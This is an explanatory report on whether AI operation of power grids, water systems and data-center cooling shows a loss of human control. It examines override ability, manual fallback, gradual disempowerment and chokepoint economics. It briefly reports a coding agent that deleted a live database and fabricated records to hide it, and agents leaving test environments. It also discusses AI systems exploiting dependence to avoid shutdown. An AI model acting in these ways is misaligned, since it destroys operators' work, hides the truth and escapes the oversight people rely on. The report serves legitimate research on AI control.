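# AI systems that run physical infrastructure as an indicator of human control

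## What it means for an AI system to run infrastructure

Power grids, water mains, telephone networks, ports and data center cooling plants depend on equipment that measures something physical and changes it. Engineers call this equipment operational technology to distinguish it from office computing. Simple automatic devices have done part of the work of running it for generations, and people have done the rest. Operators have recently begun to hand some of this work to AI software that adjusts cooling, issues certain grid commands, repairs network faults or schedules cranes, often with nobody checking each action beforehand.

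The spread of AI that runs physical infrastructure might indicate how much control people keep over the systems they depend on. Whether it is a good indicator depends partly on what "running" infrastructure means, and the word covers very different arrangements.

### The control loop

The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In a hospital's hot water system, for example, a sensor reads the temperature in the tank, and a controller compares it with the setpoint, or target, of 60 °C. If the tank has cooled to 57 °C, the controller computes a correction and sends it to an actuator, the part that does the physical work. Here the actuator is a steam valve, but in other systems it may be a breaker, switch or motor. The valve opens, the water warms, and the sensor reads again. No step waits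 for a person, which makes it a closed loop.

A careful designer adds an interlock, in this case a separate thermostat that shuts off the steam at 75 °C regardless of the controller's commands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites have more elaborate interlocks, with their own sensors and logic, that force the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. According to NIST, engineers often keep these systems independent of the main controller so that a fault in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs connect the two. An interlock blocks only the dangers its designers anticipated. The hospital's thermostat will prevent scalding but will do nothing if the tank drifts down to 40 °C, where Legionella bacteria multiply.

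Loops also nest, with one supplying the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. An AI system can operate at either level. Software that only picks the hospital's water temperature still governs what the valve does, even though another loop moves the valve.

Human involvement in running infrastructure can take three forms. With a human in the loop, the software proposes an action, such as opening a valve, and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while an engineer watches a screen and can step in. With no human involved, the software acts unsupervised. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend different arrangements for different tasks. They would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to the software because people are too slow for it. They would have a person supervise steady operation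 and predictive maintenance, and would require human approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake can do major harm. They also describe a human in command, who sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds without handling individual actions, and they reserve this role mainly for crises.

Watching a system helps only if the person watching can notice a fault and act on it within the time to harm, the interval between a wrong action and serious damage. With a hot water system, an engineer has minutes before anyone gets scalded and days before bacteria become a danger. For a short circuit on a power line, the time to harm is a fraction of a second. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners from six other countries, warns that where AI directly influences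 control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

### Fixed rules, learned controllers and agents

A thermostat follows a fixed rule, as does a protective relay, which opens a breaker when the current passes a limit. NIST notes that such field devices usually have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control center, and that small industrial controllers run closed loops with minimal human involvement. A loop that cycles once a second makes 86,400 unreviewed decisions a day.

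Fixed-rule automation may have weakened operators' manual skills, which is a real loss, but it has not passed any control to AI. An engineer decides what a protective relay will do when she chooses its limit. A colleague can read the settings and tell what the relay will do at any given current, and a replacement with the same settings will do the same thing. The unreviewed action share, the fraction of actions carried out before a person has looked at them, is therefore not enough to measure human control. Used that way, it would wrongly imply that people lost control of the power grid decades before neural networks were used there.

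A learned controller instead gets its rule from training on data or simulation. Engineers choose the data and the objective, but training may produce a rule that none of them wrote or can easily read. CISA and its partners say that accuracy can decay when the plant changes and no longer resembles the training data, that faults take longer to diagnose, and that auditors may be unable to reconstruct why the system did what it did.

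An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, has even more freedom to choose its actions. If told to cut the hospital's energy bill, an agent might lower the setpoint, change the boiler's schedule and suppress an alarm it had classed as false, a combination no engineer had listed in advance. Agents are often built on language models, and developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. Testing an agent therefore gives weaker assurance about its next action than testing a relay does.

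Much of what is called AI in infrastructure does not directly control equipment. The agencies sort uses by the Purdue Model, a standard layering of industrial systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. Most of their examples are advisory, such as flagging an anomaly, forecasting a repair, or recommending a course of action to an operator. The clearest exception is at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing. The agencies also advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This guidance is voluntary and now a year old, and it is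 better evidence of what the agencies think prudent than of what operators do.

### The indicator claim

This report examines the claim that human control declines as AI systems take over the operation of infrastructure and people lose the practical ability to take it back, regardless of who has legal authority over it.

The last clause is there because people can have legal authority over a system without the practical ability to control it. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act permits fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, but requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them, and that competent, properly authorized staff do so. A utility could meet the design requirement when it buys a system and ten years later have no staff who would know what to do after stopping it.

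The claim that an AI system runs infrastructure has three parts, which an observer can measure separately: who decides, who can override, and who could run the system without the AI. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual operation, and CISA asks for failsafes that revert to either one. For a protective relay, the fallback is conventional automation, because no human crew ever did that work. Four invented cases show how far the three parts can vary independently.

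| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can override | Who could run it without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay with a fixed rule | An engineer, in advance | Nobody, in the time available | No AI to remove |
| Learned controller for hospital hot water, full crew on shift | The software | The crew, within minutes | The same crew |
| Software proposes, one clerk approves, crew long dismissed | The clerk, formally | The clerk, by refusing | Nobody on site |
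| Agent operated remotely by a vendor, crew long dismissed | The software | The vendor | Nobody, for months |

People have more control at the hospital with the learned controller and the full crew than at the clerk's hospital, but a survey that counted human approvals would rank the clerk's hospital well ahead. The clerk can refuse a proposal but has no alternative to offer, and will presumably stop refusing after refusals have repeatedly left the hospital without hot water.

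The spread of AI operation directly measures only who makes the decisions. It indicates human control to the extent that people become less able to override the AI or operate without it as its use spreads, and whether they do is an empirical question. There is some reason to expect this, since CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. But an operator who pays for drills and spare staff can keep both abilities while the software makes every routine decision.

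A more basic objection is that people may not need to control AI systems in order to control what they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) builds a framework on that distinction. In the hospital example, patients and managers want safe hot water, and on this view they lose nothing by leaving the valve to a machine if they reliably get it. This seems right as long as they can notice when the water stops being safe and change the arrangement, so override and fallback again matter most. How much any one loss of control matters also depends on what else relies on the facility, which is the reasoning behind the argument that physical chokepoints reveal more about control than economic share does.

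### Where the idea comes from

The older literature on AI catastrophe, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly described AI systems suddenly seizing control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer scenarios, contrasts that picture with the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. In their account, human influence over the main systems of society erodes without any seizure of control, as AI systems become more capable than human experts in one domain after another.

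Both pictures led researchers to look for warning signs. Those concerned about a system seizing power look at the system itself. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), for example, points to capabilities in advanced models that undermine control, such as deception. The sign of slow erosion is a decline in what people can still do, and Kulveit and colleagues called for estimates of human disempowerment and for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes up those priorities for the armed forces. It treats detection methods as still to be developed and warns that the decline may be too subtle to notice before authority is lost.

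The indicator claim applies the gradual picture of losing human control to infrastructure, where an observer can count valves, operators and backup procedures. The most similar claim in recent work appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which says that extensive delegation may reduce human influence if dependence grows and the practical options for contesting or replacing the systems disappear. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, raises corresponding research questions, including who or what exercises effective control in normal operation and under stress, and where control passes between operators and AI.

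### Two existing frameworks

Two recent frameworks grade loss of control, and either might in principle already track whether AI systems run infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts list in advance what to watch for, then record each sighting. The paper lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, drift in behavior, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

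Sightings of seven behaviors determine the level on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the sightings come only from research settings. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that converge, and Level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments. At Level 4, there are widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and correction no longer works. The three authors decline to place the present day on the scale, but their evidence seems to rule out Levels 0 and 1. They write that all seven behaviors have appeared across experiments, research and production deployments, and they describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and fabricated records to hide it.

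The scale mentions infrastructure only at Level 5, as a place where damage cascades. All seven indicators describe the behavior of models, and the study covers general-purpose AI, chiefly language models and the agents built on them. If every water utility in a country gave control of its pumps to learned controllers and dismissed its operators, and the controllers never deceived anyone, the warning level would not change. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognize this possibility, citing Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, where a system undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exerting meaningful oversight, but they include no indicator for passive loss.

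Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, took a different route in November 2025. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough to price. They scored each for severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), using economic damage as the proxy on a logarithmic scale:

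score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Human extinction, valued at a loss of $550 trillion, scores 100. The team set its lower threshold at a loss of $1.4 billion, which scores 62, adapting a threshold that the US government set in 2011 for events of national importance. Anything below it is a "Deviation", which is harmful but easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is above the threshold and is grave and harder to contain, but still containable. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total. The team classified eight of the twelve scenarios as Bounded and four as Strict.

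Persistence is the part of this scheme most closely related to whether people can take back control. But the team used the same dollar estimate for both scores, so the persistence score adds no information. The scale also grades hypothetical outcomes, not how much infrastructure AI systems operate now, and according to a footnote, human disempowerment is outside the study's scope.

In their playbook, Stix and colleagues class critical national infrastructure as a high-stakes setting and recommend giving AI systems there only the access and permissions that the task requires. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which capable AI systems hold, or could obtain, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control once a malfunction triggers it. AI operation of grids and ports would presumably be one way to reach that state. They don't propose a way to measure how close any country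 is to it.

As of December 2026, no government agency, standards body or research institute appears to publish a regular measure of how much infrastructure AI systems operate, how much of that people could override in time, and how much they could run without AI.

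## Whether physical chokepoints say more about control than economic share

Statistics offices have long published each sector's sales and the share of national income that goes to workers, and they could presumably add the share of output that AI produces. If such economic shares tracked human control well, using them would be easier than inspecting grids and ports. The rival view is that control is better measured at a few chokepoints, which are facilities that many others need and cannot quickly replace. Economists and political scientists have done most of the relevant research, usually without AI in mind.

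### What a sector's share predicts

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that makes share look like the right measure. It concerns a change in the productivity of one producer, such as a drought that reduces what a country's dams can generate. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, restate it as follows:

d log Y = λ × d log A

For small changes, the percentage change in the economy's output equals the percentage change in a producer's productivity times the producer's sales as a share of GDP. If a sector's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, the economy loses 0.04% of its output. In this approximation, it makes no difference who the sector's customers are or whether they have an alternative.

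The theorem assumes an efficient, competitive economy, in which prices reflect what one more unit of each good is worth to its buyers. If a bakery pays 15 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, losing the last one it bought costs it about 15 cents. Adding up these losses across all customers gives the sector's share times the size of the shock.

Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with US electricity production. Each had sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so they had the same importance under Hulten's theorem. That may be right for a tiny disturbance, but losing electricity would do more damage than losing Walmart, because a power failure would close most shops, while Walmart's customers would shop elsewhere.

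### Inputs that are hard to replace

The bakery's reasoning applies to the last kilowatt-hour it bought. A hospital may value the electricity for its lobby screens at about the market price, but it values the electricity for its ventilators far more. Because a shortage turns off the screens before it reaches the ventilators, the damage grows faster than the shortage.

Baqaee and Farhi showed that Hulten's theorem is only a first approximation. The next term depends on how industries connect, how easily workers can move between them, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When this elasticity is 1, the share rule is exact for shocks of any size in their simplest model. Below 1, the rule understates the damage from large losses, and near zero, where one input can hardly replace another, it becomes useless.

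One of their special cases is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose an economy combines electricity, with a 4% share, and everything else, with 96%, and nobody can shift workers from one to the other. Then

Y = (0.96 + 0.04 × A^((θ−1)/θ))^(θ/(θ−1))

where Y is output and A is the electricity supply, both as fractions of their normal level, and θ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.2, this becomes

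Y = (0.96 + 0.04 / A⁴)^(−1/4)

If the electricity supply halves, A is 0.5 and 1/A⁴ is 16. The bracket comes to 1.6, and Y to 0.889, a loss of about 11%. The share rule, which amounts to Y = A^0.04, predicts a loss of 2.7%. If the supply falls by 80%, 1/A⁴ is 625 and the economy loses about 56% of its output, where the share rule predicts 6%. The same formula gives these losses for other elasticities:

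| Elasticity | Electricity down 10% | Electricity down 50% | Electricity down 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the share rule) | 0.4% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11.1% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 28.9% | 71.4% |

The choice of elasticity hardly matters for a 10% cut, so someone who had observed only small disturbances could easily conclude that the share rule works.

The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real grid. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies of production networks that found elasticities well below 1 over a business cycle, and sometimes very close to zero. The elasticity also rises as people adapt, so a chokepoint is most dangerous in the first days and weeks. In the first hour of a shortage, a factory without power stops. Within weeks its owner may have rented a generator or moved shifts to the night, and within years she can build her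 own supply or relocate. If adaptation raises the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5, the same halving reduces output by about 4% instead of 11%.

Losses are also smaller when workers can move into the damaged sector. Baqaee and Farhi give a formula for the opposite extreme, in which labor moves freely. With an elasticity of 0.2, halving the electricity sector's productivity reduces output by only 3.6%, and an 80% fall reduces it by about 12%. But extra workers are little use at a power station that a control system has disconnected from the grid, so the harsher formula, which assumes workers can't move, seems closer to the effect of a sudden loss of control.

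The example also shows why economic share is a misleading measure. When the supply halves, electricity's share of spending jumps from 4% to 40%, because the price rises much faster than the quantity falls. The share is only 4% on an ordinary day partly because electricity is plentiful then.

Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with the 0.23% that the share rule gives. Their figure is nearly three times as large but still under 1%, presumably because the world lost far less than half its oil and had months to adjust. The large numbers in the table apply only to deep and sudden cuts.

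Whether an AI system holds a chokepoint also depends on which part of a sector it runs. Baqaee and Farhi note that it is usually hard to substitute one industry for another but easy to substitute one firm for another within an industry. If several hundred power stations supply a grid and the others have spare capacity, an AI system that runs one of them can fail without much consequence. No similar substitute exists for an AI system that handles dispatch, the minute-to-minute decision about which plants, batteries and lines to use. Counting both equally as "AI in the power sector" would repeat the mistake of the share rule.

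### From damage to power

An economy can depend heavily on something without anybody gaining power from it. A drought can do as much harm as an embargo, but nobody controls the rain, so nobody can use it to demand concessions. "Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the standard account of how dependence becomes power, explains how some governments coerce others through networks that businesses built for convenience.

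Networks for payments, data and goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. A government with physical or legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They distinguish both from the power a country has because foreigners want to sell to its large market. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. Those firms had reason to worry largely because of America's position in the global financial network.

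Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s a large New York bank developed its own system and hoped to sell it to others. Its competitors feared becoming dependent on a rival, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. SWIFT had itself become a possible chokepoint, although the banks had not set it up to coerce anyone.

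Holding a hub did not always let a state exclude others from the network. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could both collect information from SWIFT and exclude others from it. American authorities could also collect information from the internet's hubs, but they had no domestic institutions that let them force other states off the network. The size of the American economy was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

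Farrell and Newman wrote about states, and their account may not apply unchanged to software. But it suggests that operating a chokepoint gives an operator power when the operator has discretion, is hard to replace, and can credibly withhold the service.

AI systems vary greatly in how much discretion they have. A learned controller that chooses pump speeds within a narrow range makes thousands of decisions a day, but none important enough to concern a government. An AI agent with authority to disconnect customers has much more discretion. A vendor that can change the software remotely will often have the most. In that case, AI operation of a port may shift power from the port's staff to the vendor, or to the government with jurisdiction over the vendor, without giving the AI system any power.

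A service can also be hard to replace even when its operator is not. A city cannot do without water, but if five firms sell interchangeable software for running the pumps, and the old control panel still works, none of the five has much leverage. The elasticity in the electricity example measures only the need for the service. An operator's leverage also depends on how long it takes to install a different one, which could be an afternoon or a year. People can shorten that time if they see the danger. Farrell and Newman describe how Britain nearly monopolized the communications infrastructure behind international trade before the First World War, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless.

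A threat to withhold service also has to be believable. An AI system that shut down the grid would probably shut itself down too, unless its data centers had their own power supply. Partial withholding, such as slower service for some customers, harms the operator less and is easier to deny. Law can limit withholding, as when the European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to give open access.

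These conditions do not apply to accidents. A controller that has no discretion and cannot make threats can still black out a region by mistake, and the losses would be the same as those in the table. Chokepoints therefore matter even if an AI system is very unlikely ever to bargain.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of US GDP. It compares today's AI chips to the uranium of that period, as a physical input that states can track and restrict. But it also predicts that a country's economic power will depend on how many chips it has, since AI agents running on them could do the work of a skilled labor force. That prediction supports the case for economic share, because it concerns the quantity of chips.

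### The case for economic share

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most developed version of that case. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because institutions cannot function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and customers mostly get their money from working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

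In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems came to do most work better and more cheaply, the economy would depend less on people both as workers and as consumers. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing anything, since everyone involved could be following ordinary incentives and each AI system could be doing what its owner asked.

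Their closest historical parallel is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. They argue that such a government can be more independent of its citizens because it does not need their taxes, and that it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The parallel is suggestive, but oil states differ from other states in many ways, and none has yet been able to do without human soldiers.

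Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and distributing the money, would leave citizens dependent for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. They also expect companies that profit from automation to use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the remedy harder to adopt.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes detecting the loss of human influence by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount they spend without supervision. None of these measures tracks whether AI systems run physical infrastructure.

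Relying on chokepoints alone could seriously overstate human control. In an imaginary country, trained people might staff every grid control room, port and telephone exchange while AI systems do 95% of all other work. A survey of infrastructure would show complete human control. But most citizens could no longer hurt anybody by refusing to work, and only a few thousand operators and their employers would have leverage. The survey would describe the infrastructure correctly but miss nearly everything that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

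### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Almost every step of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* has drawn objections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that people would lose economic power as a result, because people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computers the systems run on, or governments can tax them. The notes describe extreme concentration of power among a few people as a more likely result. They give a rough guess that everyone losing power, even though AI systems reliably do what people want, is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from AI systems that don't reliably do what people want.

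If this is right, AI's share of GDP is a poor measure of human control, since it could approach 100% while a small group of owners stayed in charge. One would also need to know who owned the systems. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that ownership lasts. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Even if the owners did stay in charge, most people would lose their influence, and it may not matter much to them whether AI systems or a few rich people gained it.

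Recent economic theory also makes labor's share harder to read as a warning. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labor's share in twelve industrialized economies is above the level that would maximize wages, so technology that reduced the share would raise pay. This assumes competitive markets, and the paper warns of danger to democratic governments if workers own little of the capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the tasks that require people shrink almost to nothing. Labor income can survive there if AI makes people productive enough in the remaining tasks or if enough capital accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues themselves include a simplified projection in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Wage figures could look good for years under any of these three accounts.

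*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to give AI agents a corporate identity, briefly replies that the remedies are political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might keep their votes but lose the ability to contest decisions. In its account, officials delegate to AI systems because human deliberation looks slow. With less practice, people become worse at judging what the systems do, which makes further delegation look sensible. The paper argues for this mechanism but does not measure how fast such skills decline.

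*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback loop speeds up the decline and nobody organizes against it. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, and the expectation of AI dominance could itself provoke a conflict that changes the outcome. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that today's institutions are still responsive enough to correct themselves. If institutions are less responsive than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, the remedies proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* may not work either.

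These replies weaken the prediction more than the mechanism. They give reasons to think that some people would remain in charge or that the rest would resist, but no reason to think that institutions would keep serving people they did not need.

### Replaceability in both arguments

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring economic share, but the mechanism they describe depends on how replaceable people are. Workers have leverage because employers and governments need them, and a general strike, much like an embargo, withholds something the other side needs. If AI systems could take over the strikers' jobs by the next morning, the strike would have little force, even if workers still received 60% of national income that year. A dozen technicians who alone knew how to restart a grid would have enormous leverage with a negligible share of income.

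So neither share nor size is a fundamental measure of control. Labor's share can stay high for some time after people have become replaceable, because contracts, laws and habits change slowly. It will probably fall eventually, but only well after the change has happened. Chokepoint data can show the change earlier, but only for the services they cover.

Which measure is more informative depends on the kind of control in question. The case for chokepoints is strong when assessing sudden harm, coercion, and whether people could take back a service within hours or months, because economic share doesn't measure how replaceable a service is over short periods. The theory gives no reason to prefer chokepoints when assessing whether governments and companies will still answer to ordinary people in thirty years. Ownership, tax revenue and the demand for human work seem more relevant to that question.

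### Disconnecting the operator

A reasonable objection to worrying about who runs a chokepoint is that people can often switch off an AI system that misbehaves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not count delegation as disempowerment while people can still reverse it. AI systems also have chokepoints of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could sabotage a rival's AI project relatively easily, through cyberattacks or physical strikes on data centers. If a foreign military can stop an AI system, the system's owner presumably can too.

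But disconnection reduces economic output, and the electricity example gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a country's grid depends on an AI dispatcher, and removing it would halve the electricity supply for a month while engineers rebuilt the old arrangements. With an elasticity of 0.2, the country would lose 11% of that month's output, or about 0.9% of a year's. If the dispatcher instead misbehaved by wasting 2% of the electricity supply, the same formula gives a loss of less than 0.1% of output. It would take about eleven years of waste to match the loss from one month's disconnection, so a government might rationally tolerate the waste.

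If a trained crew were on shift and a conventional control system were ready to take over, disconnecting the AI system would cause very little disruption, and nobody would tolerate the waste for a week. The technical ability to switch the system off is the same with or without this backup, but the more people depend on the system, the more misbehavior they will accept before switching it off. The system can benefit from this dependence without making any threat. Because people adapt, the disruption also declines over time if a country can get through the first few weeks. Stored fuel and backup generators therefore increase the country's control over the AI system, even though they have nothing to do with AI.

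An AI system may become harder to disconnect even before it is installed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies and individuals stop investing in the skills a task requires once they expect machines to take it over. A young engineer who expects software to run the grid in ten years has little reason to train as a dispatcher now. If enough of her peers think the same way, the utility could lose its manual fallback without any manager deciding to abolish it.

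### AI systems that break in

The discussion so far assumes that people give AI systems control of infrastructure. A system that is good enough at hacking might take control without being given it. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that might let one country subdue others without disrupting nuclear deterrence, including an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. They present this cyberweapon as hypothetical.

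The possibility of unauthorized access has become harder to dismiss. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had left their test environments, which is evidence that agents can cross boundaries meant to contain them. It is weaker evidence about physical infrastructure, where an intruder may also need to understand a particular plant and get past its interlocks.

An AI system that breaks into infrastructure may be able to do great damage quickly, but engineers will try to remove it once they discover it, and they will have no reason to depend on it. An authorized system can stay for years while the staff around it shrinks. The authorized role therefore seems more useful for lasting leverage, though it may be unnecessary for a single act of destruction.

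A country that keeps AI out of its grid entirely may still have a grid that an AI system can hack, so a low level of AI operation is weak evidence of safety. A high level of AI operation with no manual fallback is still a bad sign, because it adds dependence on AI to whatever exposure to hacking the country already had. Manual fallback gives some protection against both dangers, since a crew that can run the grid without its usual software can do so whether that software has malfunctioned or an intruder has taken it over. It gives less protection if an intruder has already wrecked the transformers.

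## Data-center cooling under AI control

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the servers produce it. In a typical design, air-cooling units blow cold air into the "cold aisles" in front of the servers and draw in the hot air from behind them. The units pass the heat to chilled water, and chillers and cooling towers release it outdoors. Conventional software runs this equipment by fixed rules. Engineers tune the rules by hand and set them cautiously, because an overheated hall costs far more than a high electricity bill.

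That caution wastes energy, so cooling became an early target for learned controllers. Several operators and research teams have published how their controllers work, including which decisions they handed over and which they kept.

### From advice to control at Google

Google's first system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy that goes to computing. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommendations that would break an operating limit. In a test at a live data center, the recommendations reduced cooling energy by 40%, and energy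 use jumped back up when the engineers turned the recommendations off. The published graph shows one typical day of testing.

Operators had to check these recommendations and carry them out by hand. In 2018 Google let the system act by itself. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the idea came from the operators. They had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following the recommendations "required too much operator effort and supervision", and they wanted to know if they could get the savings without the manual work.

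The new system ran in five-minute cycles. Software in the cloud took a snapshot of the sensor readings and fed it to neural networks, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software eliminated actions to which it assigned low confidence and any that violated safety constraints the operators had defined. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data center, where the local control system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the conventional rules would then take over.

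The local check works like an interlock. Even if the cloud software had a bug or an intruder had taken it over, it could apply only settings that passed the local check.

A person who approved every cycle would make 288 decisions a day, which is probably why the operators wanted to stop. When the system began acting without their approval, they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, supervising it with no guarantee that somebody had looked at each action. DeepMind's engineers compensated by restricting the system to a narrower operating range, which saved somewhat less energy. They reported average savings of about 30% and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

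Google has published less about the algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, until a public primary source establishes that it is. The label makes little difference to human control because the control rule came from data either way.

### Three live trials

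In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues tested a different controller on the fans and water valves of a large Google server floor. For three hours, the software varied the settings at random to learn how temperature and air pressure responded. The engineers kept each setting within a range based on past operation and limited how much it could change in each 30-second step. The controller then planned several steps ahead, carried out the first step and planned again 30 seconds later.

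The model trained on data from the random variation controlled the floor more efficiently than one trained on a week of ordinary records, which was 56 times as much data. The ordinary records were less useful because conventional controllers rarely try unusual settings, so the records contain little about the effects of those settings.

Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. The estimate is rough because they compared about a day of the new controller with a week of the old ones, and they write that a precise estimate would need longer experiments. The old controllers were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cold. The paper explains the limits on the software in detail but describes no procedure for a person to override it.

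*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of human involvement. A team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building management systems, adapted the method used in Google's data centers to two plants that chill water, one for several university buildings and the other for a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

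Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's conventional software ran the plant on alternate days so both faced similar weather. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. This is the best designed of the three comparisons, although the *Survey* rightly classes it as two field experiments and not a lasting rollout.

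Every five minutes, the controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 constraints on the settings. It then discarded any that it predicted would violate one of 24 constraints on measured results, such as water temperature. The team could guarantee that the first kind of constraint was met but not the second, because results also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. The controller violated the second kind about as often as conventional control did.

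Writing the constraints was difficult. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list all the unacceptable ones in advance. Some of their constraints conflicted, which left the controller with no permissible action. Others ruled out settings that the conventional software was using, and the team relaxed those constraints.

The plant ran on its conventional software until an operator flipped a switch to enable AI control. It reverted automatically if the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permissible action. Either Trane or the DeepMind team could also disable the controller if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume. Luo and colleagues mention that control sometimes went back to the conventional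 software, but not how often this happened or how often a person was responsible.

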